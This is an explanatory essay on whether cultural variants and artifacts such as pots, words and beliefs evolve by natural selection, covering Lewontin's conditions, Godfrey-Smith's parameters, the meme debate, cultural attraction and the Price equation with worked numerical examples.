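# Whether technological artifacts and cultural variants form genuine Darwinian populations

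## What must a collection of things be like to evolve by natural selection?

A Darwinian population is a collection of things that can evolve by natural selection. Its members vary, they pass on their differences, and they reproduce at different rates because of those differences. Finches and bacteria form such populations. Biologists, anthropologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over whether words, tools, designs and institutions do too, or only change in ways that look similar. The same question now applies to AI models, which developers copy, modify and abandon in large numbers.

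The term "Darwinian population" comes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he calls any member of such a population a Darwinian individual. A Darwinian individual need not be a person or have a mind. For example, a virus is a Darwinian individual, and a cooking pot might be one.

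Hardly anyone doubts that crafts and languages change gradually as people learn from one another. The dispute is about whether this change is a Darwinian process. Daniel Nettle, in *Hanging On To The Edges* (2017), distinguishes cultural Darwinism, the view that it is, from the weaker position of cultural evolutionary thinking, which studies the cumulative effects of individual learning across a society over time.

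### Lewontin's three conditions

The most common statement of what natural selection requires comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

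He later changed the third condition to require only that offspring resemble their parents in the trait that is evolving. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) explains why this is enough with a simple case. Suppose tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families. Average height will rise in the next generation, even if tall and short members of that generation then reproduce equally. So the usual short list of conditions is variation, differences in reproduction that depend on it, and heredity.

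Lewontin himself pointed out that his conditions do not mention genes, and that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of genes or culture. The conditions also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of broth will change in relative numbers if one divides faster. Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve, and he could point to an example among molecules. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues had put an RNA molecule in a tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced mutants, some of which multiplied faster than the original under particular conditions. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, this mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes.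 Without it, both doubled every minute.

Lewontin thought that direct evidence of selection was almost entirely missing for most other units, from cells to whole species. The same caution applies to culture, because even though the conditions are general, someone still has to show that a particular population meets them.

The list also omits random mutation. Godfrey-Smith leaves it out deliberately, because selection can act on variation biased in one direction, even a useful one, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. Not everyone agrees, and one of the exceptions he cites is the 1999 essay *Does Culture Evolve?*, which Lewontin co-wrote. Godfrey-Smith also sees no theoretical importance in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, since preference and choice play a large part in many cases that biologists call natural.

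Heredity requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than individuals picked at random from the two generations do. Some theorists require replicators, things such as genes, whose structure passes to their copies almost unchanged, but Godfrey-Smith argues that selection can occur without them.

### Two designs of pot

Suppose a village owns 100 cooking pots, 50 with thin walls and 50 with thick ones. Thin pots heat faster, so potters choose them more often as models for new work. Before it breaks, each thin pot serves as the model for three new pots and each thick pot for two. The next generation has 150 thin pots and 100 thick ones, so the thin share rises from 50% to 60%. The generation after that has 450 thin and 200 thick, or 69% thin, and the next has 1,350 and 400, or 77%. If p is the thin share in one generation, the share in the next is 3p / (3p + 2(1 − p)).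 The ratio of thin to thick grows by half each generation, even if no potter intends or notices it, and after ten generations thin pots make up more than 98% of the total.

If every pot were thin to begin with, the village would end up with more pots, but there would be no mix of designs to change. If potters ignored wall thickness when choosing a pot to copy, both designs would leave the same number of successors on average, and each design's share would stay near 50%, apart from chance variation.

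Without heredity, a preference for thin models does not make thin pots more common. If potters still prefer thin models three to two, but the clay makes half of all new pots thin-walled whatever the potter was copying, the first round yields 250 pots, 125 of each kind. The split stays even in every later generation, although potters continue to prefer thin models.

A rising share does not prove selection, either. A flood might destroy the workshops that held most of the thick pots. Or thin pots might happen to have a red glaze, and potters might copy them for the glaze. Redness would then evolve by selection, and thinness would spread only because the red pots are also thin. Godfrey-Smith deals with both cases by adding a causal requirement. In his summary, evolution by natural selection is change in a population due to variation among its members, where the variation causes different rates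 of reproduction and the offspring inherit it. Rates matter because the number of offspring alone does not determine how fast a type grows. If one type of cell splits in two every day and another every second day, both leave two offspring per cell, but the faster type doubles daily while the slower grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day.

A population can also meet all three conditions without changing. Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, with twelve individuals at three levels of wealth. The richest leave the most offspring. Wealth runs in families, with a heritability of 0.74, where 1 would mean that differences between parents reappear at full size in their offspring. But offspring also tend to be poorer than their parents, which exactly cancels the advantage of the rich, so the next generation has the same make-up as the last. The exact cancellation is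 contrived, but a bias in inheritance could realistically work against selection. This matters a good deal for culture, where learners may routinely alter what they receive in one direction.

### Minimal, paradigm and marginal cases

The village pots meet the three conditions, and so would many other things. According to Abrantes in *Culture and Transitions in Individuality*, Godfrey-Smith's book treats these conditions as only a permissive "minimal concept" of a Darwinian population. Paradigm cases also have the features that let selection build complex adaptations such as eyes and wings. Marginal cases meet the minimal conditions, sometimes barely, but lack many of these features. Most of the interesting arguments about culture concern where a population falls on this range, and Godfrey-Smith uses a set of parameters to place it.

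Fidelity of heredity is the most familiar condition. A photocopied recipe preserves the original text, whereas a guest who recreates a dish from memory after one dinner may keep little beyond the main ingredient. If fidelity falls far enough, improvements disappear about as fast as they arise, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Abundance of variation is a separate condition. If every bakery in a town sells the same white loaf, customers have nothing to select between, however faithfully the bakers follow the recipe.

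Competition for reproduction measures how far one member's success reduces another's. A household that buys one dining table will not buy a second, so each sale of one design costs its rivals a sale. Jokes compete much less, because a person who tells one can easily tell another. Lewontin's example of bacteria in surplus broth shows that selection can occur without such competition. Godfrey-Smith still treats competition as a core attribute of paradigm cases. John Matthewson defends and develops that claim in *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022), while agreeing that other attributes also matter.

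The next parameter is the smoothness of the fitness landscape. Biologists imagine all possible designs laid out as a landscape, with similar designs side by side and height representing reproductive success. On a smooth landscape, small changes in design have small effects. For example, a pot heats slightly faster if its wall is a millimetre thinner. A population can climb such a landscape step by step. On a rugged landscape, small changes can have large effects. Cutting a millimetre off one notch of a door key, for instance, may leave it unable to open anything. A population on a rugged landscape easily gets stuck on a low peak, with no path of small improvements to a higher one.

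The last factor is how much success depends on intrinsic features, which belong to a thing itself, like its chemical composition, rather than to its relations with other things, like being somebody's cousin. A tune's spread depends on its intrinsic features if people hum it because it is catchy, but not, or not mainly, if it spreads because a record company paid for advertising. This factor is one of Godfrey-Smith's chief reasons for doubting that Darwinism will transform the social sciences. He argues that Darwinian models fit people's culture less well the more unequal the power relations among them are.

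By these measures the pots are a mixed case. Their success depends on an intrinsic property, how well they heat, and small changes in wall thickness probably make small differences to that success. But the village has only two designs, so selection between them ends once thin pots have taken over. To develop something as intricate as a pressure cooker, potters would have to keep producing new variants and copying the better ones accurately enough for improvements to accumulate.

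Godfrey-Smith has three more parameters for collectives such as animal bodies and insect colonies: whether each new collective starts from a narrow bottleneck like a single cell, whether some parts specialise in reproduction, and how tightly the parts depend on one another. None of the eight parameters has a threshold that a population must meet to count as Darwinian. He warns against drawing sharp borders around natural selection, and a borderline population may be somewhat Darwinian.

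### People and the variants they carry

A cultural variant is one of several alternative ideas, skills, practices or designs that people acquire from one another. Thin and thick walls are cultural variants, and so are two words for the same tool. Cultural variants and the people who carry them are different populations, whose members reproduce in different ways, but people discussing culture often confuse the two.

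Suppose first that the members of the population are people. Daughters learn pottery from their mothers, and families that cook in thin pots save fuel, eat better and raise more children. People then vary, the variation affects how many children they have, and the children resemble their parents. This is natural selection among human beings, though the trait is passed on by teaching rather than by genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cultural Evolution* explains that selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, whatever the reason for the resemblance. Abrantes quotes Godfrey-Smith's remark that a case like this is "not a new application of the theory, in fact, but an ordinary one".

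In a population of cultural variants, a variant reproduces when people copy it. A pot's offspring are the pots that people model on it, regardless of how many children the potter has.

The two kinds of success can conflict, since a practice can spread even though the people who adopt it have fewer children. In a 1981 classic of the field, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman asked why Italian women had gone from about five children each to about two. Selection among the women cannot be the reason, since those with large families left more descendants. If daughters had learned family size only from their mothers, large families would have remained the norm. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman proposed that women also learned from their peers and from other women of their mothers' generation. In their model, small families would not have become the norm if women had simply adopted whichever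 family size was most common around them. Women must have been ready to have small families when only a few of the women they knew had done so.

People can form a Darwinian population with respect to a cultural trait even when the variants of that trait do not. Suppose the children of certain fishing families become bold at sea through years of trips, stories and scoldings, and that bold people catch more fish and raise more children. Boldness then spreads by selection on people. But it would be hard to identify one instance of boldness as the offspring of another, and there may be no population of reproducing variants. Evidence that culture affects who has children therefore does not settle whether ideas and designs themselves evolve by selection.

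Whether behaviours can evolve by natural selection depends largely on how people learn them. Godfrey-Smith compared several rules that people might follow when they update their behaviour. Under "imitate your best neighbour", each person adopts the behaviour of whichever neighbour did best, so every new instance of a behaviour has a definite source, and rewarding behaviours are copied more often. Under "copy the common", people do what most of their neighbours do, so no single neighbour is the source. He argues that the first rule can support a Darwinian process among behaviours but the second cannot.

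Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, compare cultural items to pathogens, which form a population living inside a population of hosts. They set out four frames, each nested in the one before. The widest covers any system of items of different types whose frequencies change. The second, the evolutionary population, requires that earlier frequencies largely explain later ones. The third, selection, also requires that the items vary, inherit and differ in fitness, and the narrowest adds replication. People call all four "Darwinian" in some sense, which accounts for a fair amount of the disagreement. Claidière and colleagues hold that culture always fits the two wider frames but fits the selection frame only under certain circumstances.

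Theorists of culture do not always say which frame they are using. The philosopher Tim Lewens suggests that those who treat genes and culture as two systems of inheritance think about culture in terms of populations without claiming that cultural items evolve by natural selection. Houkes (2012) disagrees in *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*. He grants that some of their models fit Lewens's description but doubts that those models explain much that is new. He also finds a more ambitious project in these theorists' accounts of why their work matters.

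### Darwin, Butler and the objections

Darwin himself applied natural selection to language. He called the formation of languages and of species "curiously parallel", and he drew on the work of linguists who, according to *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, were already constructing family trees of languages. A family tree shows descent but not what causes change. Darwin went further in *The Descent of Man*, where he endorsed the linguist Max Müller's view that words and grammatical forms struggle for life in every language, with the shorter and easier ones gaining ground, and wrote that the survival of favoured words "is natural selection".

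Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, thinks that Darwin was too quick to attribute the trend towards short words to selection. If speakers tend to shorten words as they learn them, a language's words will become shorter even when no word attracts more learners than any other. We therefore cannot tell from the trend alone which process produced it.

Samuel Butler had applied the idea to machines several years before *The Descent of Man*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that Butler, later known as a novelist, obtained a copy of *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in New Zealand. In June 1863 he sent a letter signed "Cellarius" to a Christchurch newspaper, The Press, under the title *Darwin Among the Machines*. The letter ends with a call to destroy every machine on earth, and it is unclear how seriously he meant this, but its observations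 are sharp. Butler proposed that usefulness to people plays the part among machines that natural selection plays among animals and plants. He took the watch to be a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and he suggested that useless leftover parts in some machines reveal their ancestry. He also saw that machines depend on people to make the next generation, which is an obvious difficulty for the idea. Theorists now call this scaffolded reproduction, in which machinery outside a thing reproduces it, as when a cell copies a virus.

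Cultural evolution became a mathematical science in the 1970s and 1980s, when Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and then Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, adapted the equations of population genetics. Researchers have argued ever since about what those equations describe, although Godfrey-Smith judged in *SFI Cultural Evolution Workshop*, his summary of a 2014 meeting in Santa Fe, that many of the remaining disagreements are empirical.

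Critics of the Darwinian view raise five main objections. First, people rebuild ideas and practices from what they see and hear rather than truly copying them, so the heredity that selection needs may be absent. Second, inventors improve things on purpose, and their foresight may play the role that selection plays in nature. Third, people blend what they learn from several sources, which may average away the variation. Fourth, many artifacts draw on so many earlier ones that it is unclear which, if any, is the parent. Fifth, firms and institutions often last for centuries without producing anything like offspring.

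## Do ideas and practices copy themselves?

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that culture has its own replicators, which he named memes. His examples included tunes, catchphrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots. If he was right, culture has the heredity that Darwinian evolution requires, because a tune passes from one brain to another almost unchanged, much as a gene passes from parent to child. Tunes that people find easy to remember and repeat then become more common, whether or not they benefit anyone.

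The psychologist Susan Blackmore explains in *Gene and Meme* (2024) that Dawkins meant memes to illustrate and promote "universal Darwinism", the view that evolution must follow wherever anything copies information with variation and selection. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the idea in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), and Blackmore quotes his description of Darwin's theory as "a scheme for creating Design out of Chaos without the aid of Mind". For Dennett, natural selection was an algorithm, a procedure that gives the same result in any material, so it could apply to ideas as well as genes. Blackmore went further in *The Meme Machine* (1999), where she defined a meme as whatever people pass on by imitation. She argued that memes had also shaped human genes, because once our ancestors began to imitate, good imitators had an advantage and larger brains spread.

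Genes leave more or fewer copies depending on whether the animal carrying them finds food or starves. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which pass on their structure, from interactors, whose success or failure in their surroundings determines which replicators leave more copies. In the pottery village, the know-how for making thin walls would be the replicator and the pot would be the interactor. The know-how spreads because cooks notice that thin pots heat faster.

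This distinction is harder to draw in culture than in biology. An animal's scars do not alter the genes it passes on, but an apprentice who learns by studying a finished pot may copy its accidental features along with its design. Claidière and colleagues make a similar point about folktales, where a telling creates memories in the listeners and those memories lead to new tellings. Folktales have no equivalent of the germline, the cells that carry genes to the next generation regardless of what happens to the rest of the body.

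Memetics, the study of culture as a population of memes, never became an established science. The *Journal of Memetics* ran from 1997 to 2005. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, who wanted to rescue the meme concept, called the field "empirically moribund" and blamed catch-all definitions. If a meme is whatever people pass on by imitation, memes exist as soon as anyone imitates anything, and no observation could count against them. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White complains that memeticists stretched the word "replicator" to cover imitation and then concluded that Darwinism must apply.

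Researchers continued to study cultural evolution without the concept of memes. *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution* (Brinitzer 2024) recounts the first presidential election of the Cultural Evolution Society, which 600 founding members had set up in 2015. Peter Richerson, of what Brinitzer calls the California school, won over 70% of the vote against Dan Sperber, of the Paris school. Neither thought that culture consists of gene-like replicators, but they disagreed about what this implies.

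### The scribble and the star

The most precise argument against memes comes from Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*. He set three minimal conditions for calling one thing, B, a replica of another, A:

1. A helps to cause B.
2. B resembles A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B gets the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

A chain of similar items, each of which causes the next, can meet the first two conditions and still fail the third. In contagious laughter, for example, one person's laugh sets off another's and the two sound alike, but the second person already knew how to laugh.

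Sperber's main illustration is a pair of drawing games. In each, the first person in a line redraws a figure, and each person after that sees only the previous drawing and redraws it. In one game, the figure is a meaningless scribble. The drawers can only copy what is in front of them, so errors accumulate, and the tenth scribble may look little like the first. In the other, the figure is a five-pointed star, and the tenth drawing will still be a star, because a person who sees a star with a shaky corner recognises it as a star and draws a normal one.

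The star seems to be a much better replicator than the scribble mostly because each drawer already knew what a star looks like. The scribbles resemble each other less, but whatever resemblance they have comes from the previous drawing. Someone could therefore put a shuffled pile of scribbles roughly back in order by looking for shared errors, but would find few such clues in the stars.

Dawkins had used a similar pair of games to defend memes in his foreword to *The Meme Machine*. When children copy a picture of a Chinese junk from one another, the drawings soon stop looking like a junk. When they teach one another to fold a paper junk, they may still be making good ones many steps later, because a child who sees a corner folded slightly off centre understands that it belongs in the centre. Dawkins concluded that the instructions are passed on intact. Sperber replied that people can imitate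 only what they can perceive, and they can't perceive instructions. In his view, each child sees a corner land near the middle, guesses what the other child was trying to do, and works out the rule anew.

A tradition's stability is poor evidence of copying. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, compares culture to a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than its original. If someone keeps feeding the copies back in, the page eventually turns black. Every copy after that is perfect, and someone who saw only those copies would think the machine worked. In Morin's view, people may likewise look like good copiers because the traditions we see have already settled into forms that suit human minds.

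### Reconstruction and cultural attraction

Scott Atran argues in *The Trouble with Memes* that high-fidelity transmission is the exception in culture. Claidière and colleagues, more cautiously, think that most learning combines copying with construction, in proportions that vary from case to case. A child who learns the word "dog" does both. She imitates the sound, but she has to infer the meaning. If someone says "what a nice dog!" while looking at a terrier, she has to work out that the word covers poodles but not cats.

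They also describe a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. A student taking notes writes the word correctly, probably without noticing. If people only copied, everyone who learned from the student would inherit the misspelling, like a mutation. Because the student reconstructs the word, the error disappears after one step.

This example supports Sperber less than it first appears to. The student had already learned the correct form from many sources, such as teachers and books, so the information that fixed the error is itself part of culture. The example shows that the lecturer's word is not the parent of the student's word, but spelling could still be inherited from those other sources.

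When many learners change what they receive in similar directions, their versions converge on certain forms, called attractors. This process is cultural attraction. Claidière and colleagues give the meaning of "red" as an example. A child's colour vision makes certain shades stand out, and she bases her meaning of the word on those shades rather than on the first thing she hears called red or an average of all the samples she has seen. People settle on similar meanings because their colour vision works in much the same way. Vision helps less with "crimson" or "indigo", whose meanings vary more from person to person.

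*If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, by Alberto Acerbi and Alex Mesoudi, describes an experiment by Xu and colleagues that tested whether colour words drift in this way. The researchers invented words and paired them with colour shades at random. The first participant learned these pairings, and each later participant learned from the previous one's pairings, in chains of 13 participants. The random vocabularies gradually came to divide up the colours much as real languages do.

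Selection cannot explain this result, because each learner had only one source and no competing vocabularies to choose between. All the change came from the learners' alterations. Part of the later vocabularies' structure came from the participants' perception and habits rather than from the vocabulary that started the chain. However, the participants already spoke a language with colour words, so the experiment does not by itself separate the influence of human vision from that of the vocabulary they grew up with.

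Sperber used "attractor" to mean a statistical pattern in how people change what they learn, not a force that attracts ideas. The pattern still needs a causal explanation. *What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell 2017) distinguishes four ways researchers have used the term: for a pattern in how individuals alter variants, for a point around which variants cluster, for a variant that is becoming more common, and for the equilibrium where a population settles. A variant can be an attractor in one sense but not another. For example, it may become more common simply because people prefer to copy it, even if no one changes other variants to resemble it.

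### Selection without replicators

Memeticists and their critics often both assume that selection needs replicators. Memeticists infer that memes must be replicators, while some critics infer that selection cannot explain culture. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) granted the critics' premises for the sake of argument, including inaccurate learning and strong attractors, and built three models to test whether the critics' conclusion follows.

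Henrich and Boyd's first model concerns beliefs about the moon. A belief can fall anywhere between 0, where the moon is a conscious being with moods and aims, and 1, where it is a lump of rock. Mixed beliefs are possible but hard to keep in mind. Each learner watches one other person, infers that person's belief, and shifts it towards 0 if it is below 0.6 or towards 1 if it is above. In their simulation, each shift covers half the distance to that end. Someone who learns from a person at 0.4 ends up at 0.2, and the next learner at 0.1. Similarly, 0.8 becomes 0.9 and then 0.95. After a few rounds almost everyone is close to one end or the other, so the population has two distinct variants even though nobody copied a belief exactly.

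The model also includes weak selection. Learners are 5% more likely to choose a given person at 1 as their model than a given person at 0. Once the beliefs have separated, if p is the share of people at 1, the share in the next round is

1.05p / (1.05p + (1 − p)).

The formula is the same as for the village pots, with 1.05 and 1 in place of three and two. If the starting beliefs are evenly spread, about 40% of people begin above the dividing line. Ignoring chance variation, their share grows to 41.2% after one round of selection and passes 90% after a little over fifty rounds. Selection is much weaker than the attractors that determine which variants exist, but it still determines which variant takes over.

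Nicolas Claidière and Sperber objected that this result depends on two convenient assumptions. The first is that the belief selection favours is also an attractor. If people admired mixed theories of the moon instead, the population would still end up at 0 or 1, but which one would depend on both selection and attraction. The second is that learners never escape an attractor's range. Claidière and Sperber built a model of smoking in which learners prefer to copy light smokers but then tend towards either no cigarettes or 25 a day. When learners can escape, the outcome depends on the relative strength of selection and attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi find this more convincing than the claim that selection always decides the outcome. But Henrich and Boyd's main point still holds, since selection can act on beliefs that people reconstruct.

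The second model deals with plain error. Suppose there are two beliefs, A and B, and that 20% of the time a learner misjudges the belief of the person they are watching. If 90% of people hold A and each learner watches one person, only 74% of the next generation will hold A, then 64%, then 59%. The population soon approaches an even split, and only very strong selection could prevent it.

Now suppose each learner watches ten people and adopts whichever belief seems more common. Learners still misjudge each person 20% of the time, but their correct judgements usually outnumber their mistakes. If everyone holds A, a learner has about a 2% chance of adopting B, which requires misjudging more than five of the ten people, or exactly five and then losing a coin toss. If 90% of the population holds A at first, the share now rises to 94% in one generation and levels off at about 97%. A population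 that begins with mostly B stays mostly B for the same reason, so neighbouring groups can keep different traditions even though their members learn badly. Selection can still change the majority view. When Henrich and Boyd made holders of A twice as successful and let learners favour successful people, belief A spread.

Conformity does not remove all copying errors, so selection on culture has to be fairly strong to produce adaptations. Henrich and Boyd think it usually is, since new products and practices can take over within decades. A harder problem is that a learner who follows the majority of ten people has no single source. Godfrey-Smith thinks this "copy the common" rule cannot support a Darwinian process among behaviours. The population keeps the same mix of beliefs from one generation to the next, but no belief is clearly the parent of another.

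Henrich and Boyd's third model does without separate variants. Each person has some level of skill, say at making arrows, and every learner tries to copy the best arrow maker in the group. Most fall short, typically by an amount α. But their results are spread out, by an amount β, so a few do better than the person they copied, through luck or a useful misunderstanding. With N learners, average skill changes in each round by

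−α + β(0.577 + ln N),

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Skill builds up if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). When the typical loss is four times the spread, 31 learners are enough, and when it is six times the spread, the group needs 227. Varied mistakes help, because selection can pick out the lucky ones, while mistakes that all go in the same direction do harm.

This result requires learners to know who the best arrow maker is. Morin points out that even a hunter's success is hard to judge, and that prestige may be an unreliable guide to competence. If learners often choose the wrong person, selection is weaker than the formula implies.

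### How far the two schools disagree

The models show that selection can work without replicators, but they do not show that it explains most of culture. Claidière and colleagues describe four nested frames. Memetics places culture in the narrowest, replication, and most of the California school's models belong in the next narrowest, selection. Claidière and colleagues think that culture as a whole fits only the two wider frames, in which items need not reproduce.

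Claidière and colleagues illustrate the difference with two pronunciations of "data", "dar-ta" and "day-ta". In their example, whose numbers are invented, each use of either pronunciation leads to five later uses of the same one, so neither has an advantage in producing more of its own kind. But English speakers who hear "dar-ta" often turn it into "day-ta", which suits English sound patterns better. Each "dar-ta" therefore also leads to four uses of "day-ta", while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". If "day-ta" starts as one use in a thousand, it reaches 44% after a single step and eventually settles at 86%.

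If one pronunciation very rarely changed into the other, and one led to five copies of itself while the other led to four, the same arithmetic would describe ordinary selection. Claidière and colleagues therefore treat selection as the special case of attraction in which a type spreads mainly by producing more of its own kind.

Acerbi and Mesoudi reply that attraction in this broad sense covers almost any directional change in culture, which the California school had been modelling since the 1980s. They prefer to reserve "attraction" for changes that learners make during transmission, and they equate this with guided variation, a standard part of Boyd and Richerson's models. On their reading, both schools accept that people sometimes select variants and sometimes transform them, and differ mainly in which of the two they study. Selection matters more when parents name a baby, since they usually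 pick an existing name unaltered, while transformation matters more when people retell *Cinderella* in their own words.

The answer can also depend on what counts as the item. Most retellings of *Cinderella* keep the plot almost intact but few of the sentences. Dracula may owe his success to both attraction and selection. Attraction could explain why people everywhere like stories about the undead, and selection could explain why this particular vampire became more famous than the others.

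Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, had already called much of their disagreement with Richerson and Boyd "only apparent", though they thought the two sides still really disagreed about the role of attraction. Morin and Buskell both resist equating attraction with guided variation. In guided variation, a person first learns a practice faithfully and later improves it. In attraction, the change happens during learning, and Morin adds that the same mental processes preserve a story that suits them and distort one that does not. This difference matters more for the psychology of learning than for whether culture evolves by selection, because in both cases the learner passes on something different from what they received, and the change does not come from some variants being copied more often than others.

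Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas compared the two processes directly, using disgusting stories, in experiments that Acerbi and Mesoudi review. In one experiment, participants retold stories from memory along a chain, and the disgusting details survived better than the milder ones. In another, participants chose which stories to read and pass on but could not alter them. The disgusting material again survived better, and the mild material had vanished by the end of the chains, whereas some of it had survived the retellings. Selection therefore seems to have had the larger effect.

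### What remains of the meme

Sperber's objection defeats the claim that cultural items in general are replicators like genes. It also removes the easiest evidence for that claim, since a long chain of similar stories or stars may involve little copying. But Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents, and reconstruction does not always prevent that. If there is only one attractor, and every learner ends up with the same form whatever they were shown, there is no heredity, just as there was none when the clay determined how thick a pot would be. If there are two or more attractors and learners usually end up at the one nearest to what they saw, differences between sources reappear in the learners, and selection can act on them.

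Some cultural items do meet all three of Sperber's conditions. Medieval scribes who copied *The Canterbury Tales* also copied one another's omissions and insertions, and researchers have used these shared errors to reconstruct how the manuscripts are related. The manuscripts are in this way more like the scribbles than the stars. But copying can be inaccurate even when it needs no skill. When Facebook users copied and pasted short texts by hand, a study found a mutation rate of 11%. Some of the changes were political. Conservatives rewrote a line about people who could not afford health insurance as a complaint about government involvement in health care.

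Practical skills often require close copying too. One wrong move out of ten can ruin a Windsor knot, and the tangle gives little hint of which move it was. In an experiment by Emma Flynn and Kenny Smith, adults watched someone open a puzzle box with a mixture of useful and useless actions. When the experimenter demonstrated, they tended to copy the useless actions even if the box was transparent and they could see that these did nothing. When another participant demonstrated, they tended to copy the useless actions only if the box was opaque. Acerbi and Mesoudi suspect that people copy a technology more faithfully the less they understand how it works. If so, an apprentice is more likely to preserve a potter's unexplained firing routine than the shape of a handle, which anyone can see how to change.

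## Does deliberate improvement rule out natural selection?

People often produce new cultural variants in pursuit of a goal. Potters and engineers, for example, think about what might work before they make anything. This makes cultural variants much less random than genetic mutations, which do not arise because an animal would benefit from them. Claidière and colleagues count this among the known differences between culture and biology. In biology, selection separates the useful mutations from the rest. If a potter's foresight already explains why her new pot is better than the old one, selection may have little left to explain.

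### Directed, Lamarckian and intelligent change

Critics call cultural change "directed", "Lamarckian" or "intelligent", sometimes all at once, but these words mean different things.

Variation is directed when changes go one way more often than another. The direction need not be an improvement, and nobody has to intend it. Speakers who clip long words in casual talk shorten a language's words without planning to.

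"Lamarckian", after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, usually refers to the inheritance of characteristics that parents acquire during their lives. Darwin believed in such inheritance too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he supposed that every part of the body gives off particles called gemmules, which carry acquired traits to the offspring through the sex cells. Nettle points out that Lamarck's theory had another component, in which organisms change to meet a felt need. That component makes variation directed, but the inheritance of acquired characteristics need not. If an apprentice copies an accidental dent in his teacher's pot, the new pot inherits an acquired characteristic that meets no need.

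Variation is intelligent when someone with a goal anticipates what a change will do, but they can be wrong. Suppose a potter adds sand to her clay because of a mistaken theory, and the sand is as likely to weaken the pot as to strengthen it. Her change is deliberate, but her reasoning does not make a better pot more likely. How much intelligence steers variation toward improvement is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a door wedge and a violin.

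The philosopher William James gave an early answer to the objection. In an 1880 essay discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that the key to Darwin's theory was separating the causes of variation from the causes of selection. James treated great individuals as Darwin treated spontaneous variations. A theory of social change could take such people as given and study how the social environment adopts or rejects them and their gifts.

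However, inventors often know what their society is likely to adopt. A potter whose customers want thin pots will try to make them thin, so the customers' preferences affect which variants appear as well as which ones spread. The two causes that James separated are then partly the same.

### Guided variation and biased copying

Boyd and Richerson distinguish two ways people's judgement can change a culture. In guided variation, a person acquires a variant from others, modifies it through their own learning or experiment, and passes on the modified version. In biased copying, which they call biased transmission, a person is more likely to adopt some existing variants than others.

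In guided variation, a potter might learn from her mother, discover that thinner walls heat faster, and teach her children to make thinner pots. If she instead copies the thinnest pot she can find in the village, that is biased copying. Many people do both. Claidière and colleagues describe fishermen who adapt their hooks to the local fish, partly by trial and error and partly by imagining how a hook of a given size and shape would work.

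Biased copying can require very little insight. Learners may judge the variants themselves, but they may also copy whatever is common or whatever prestigious people do. Richerson and Boyd defend copying prestigious people because it is much easier to see who is successful than to work out how they succeeded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, fieldwork in Fiji by Henrich and Broesch found that people known for success in one activity, such as growing yams, were also more likely to be asked for advice about others, such as fishing. Someone who copies a good yam grower's fishing methods has chosen deliberately, but without knowing much about fishing.

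Biased copying is a form of selection, because it makes some variants leave more copies than others. A deliberate choice between existing designs therefore supports the Darwinian view, much as a breeder's choice between animals does. Only deliberate changes to the designs present a difficulty. Unlike biased copying, such changes do not require a mix of existing designs. A potter can make the next pot thinner even if every pot in the village is identical.

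### The Price equation

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that separates these two sources of change exactly. Suppose a workshop has several designs. Let z be a design's quality, w the number of copies people make of it, and Δz the average quality of those copies minus the quality of the original. A bar over a letter means the average over all the original designs.

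To find the average quality of the next generation, add up the quality of all the copies and divide by the number of copies. A design with w copies contributes w(z + Δz) to the total, so the new average is

(average of wz + average of wΔz) / w̄.

The change in average quality, Δz̄, is this number minus the old average, z̄. Multiplying through by w̄ gives

w̄Δz̄ = (average of wz − w̄z̄) + average of wΔz.

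The part in brackets is the covariance of w and z, a measure of how far designs with higher quality also have more copies. The Price equation is therefore usually written

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz),

where E means the average. The covariance is the selection term, the change due to unequal copying. The rest is the transmission term, the change that people make during copying, in which designs with more copies count for more.

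Suppose the workshop has four designs, with quality 1, 2, 3 and 4. Nobody copies the worst, one person copies each of the middle two, and two people copy the best. Every copier raises the quality of the design they copy by 0.5.

| Quality of original | Number of copies | Quality of each copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | none made |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.5 |

The originals average 2.5 and the four copies average 3.75, so mean quality rose by 1.25. The average number of copies per design is 1. The average of wz is (0 + 2 + 3 + 8) / 4 = 3.25, so the selection term is 3.25 − 2.5 = 0.75. The transmission term is 0.5, since every copier added that amount. Selection produced three-fifths of the improvement, and the copiers' changes produced the rest.

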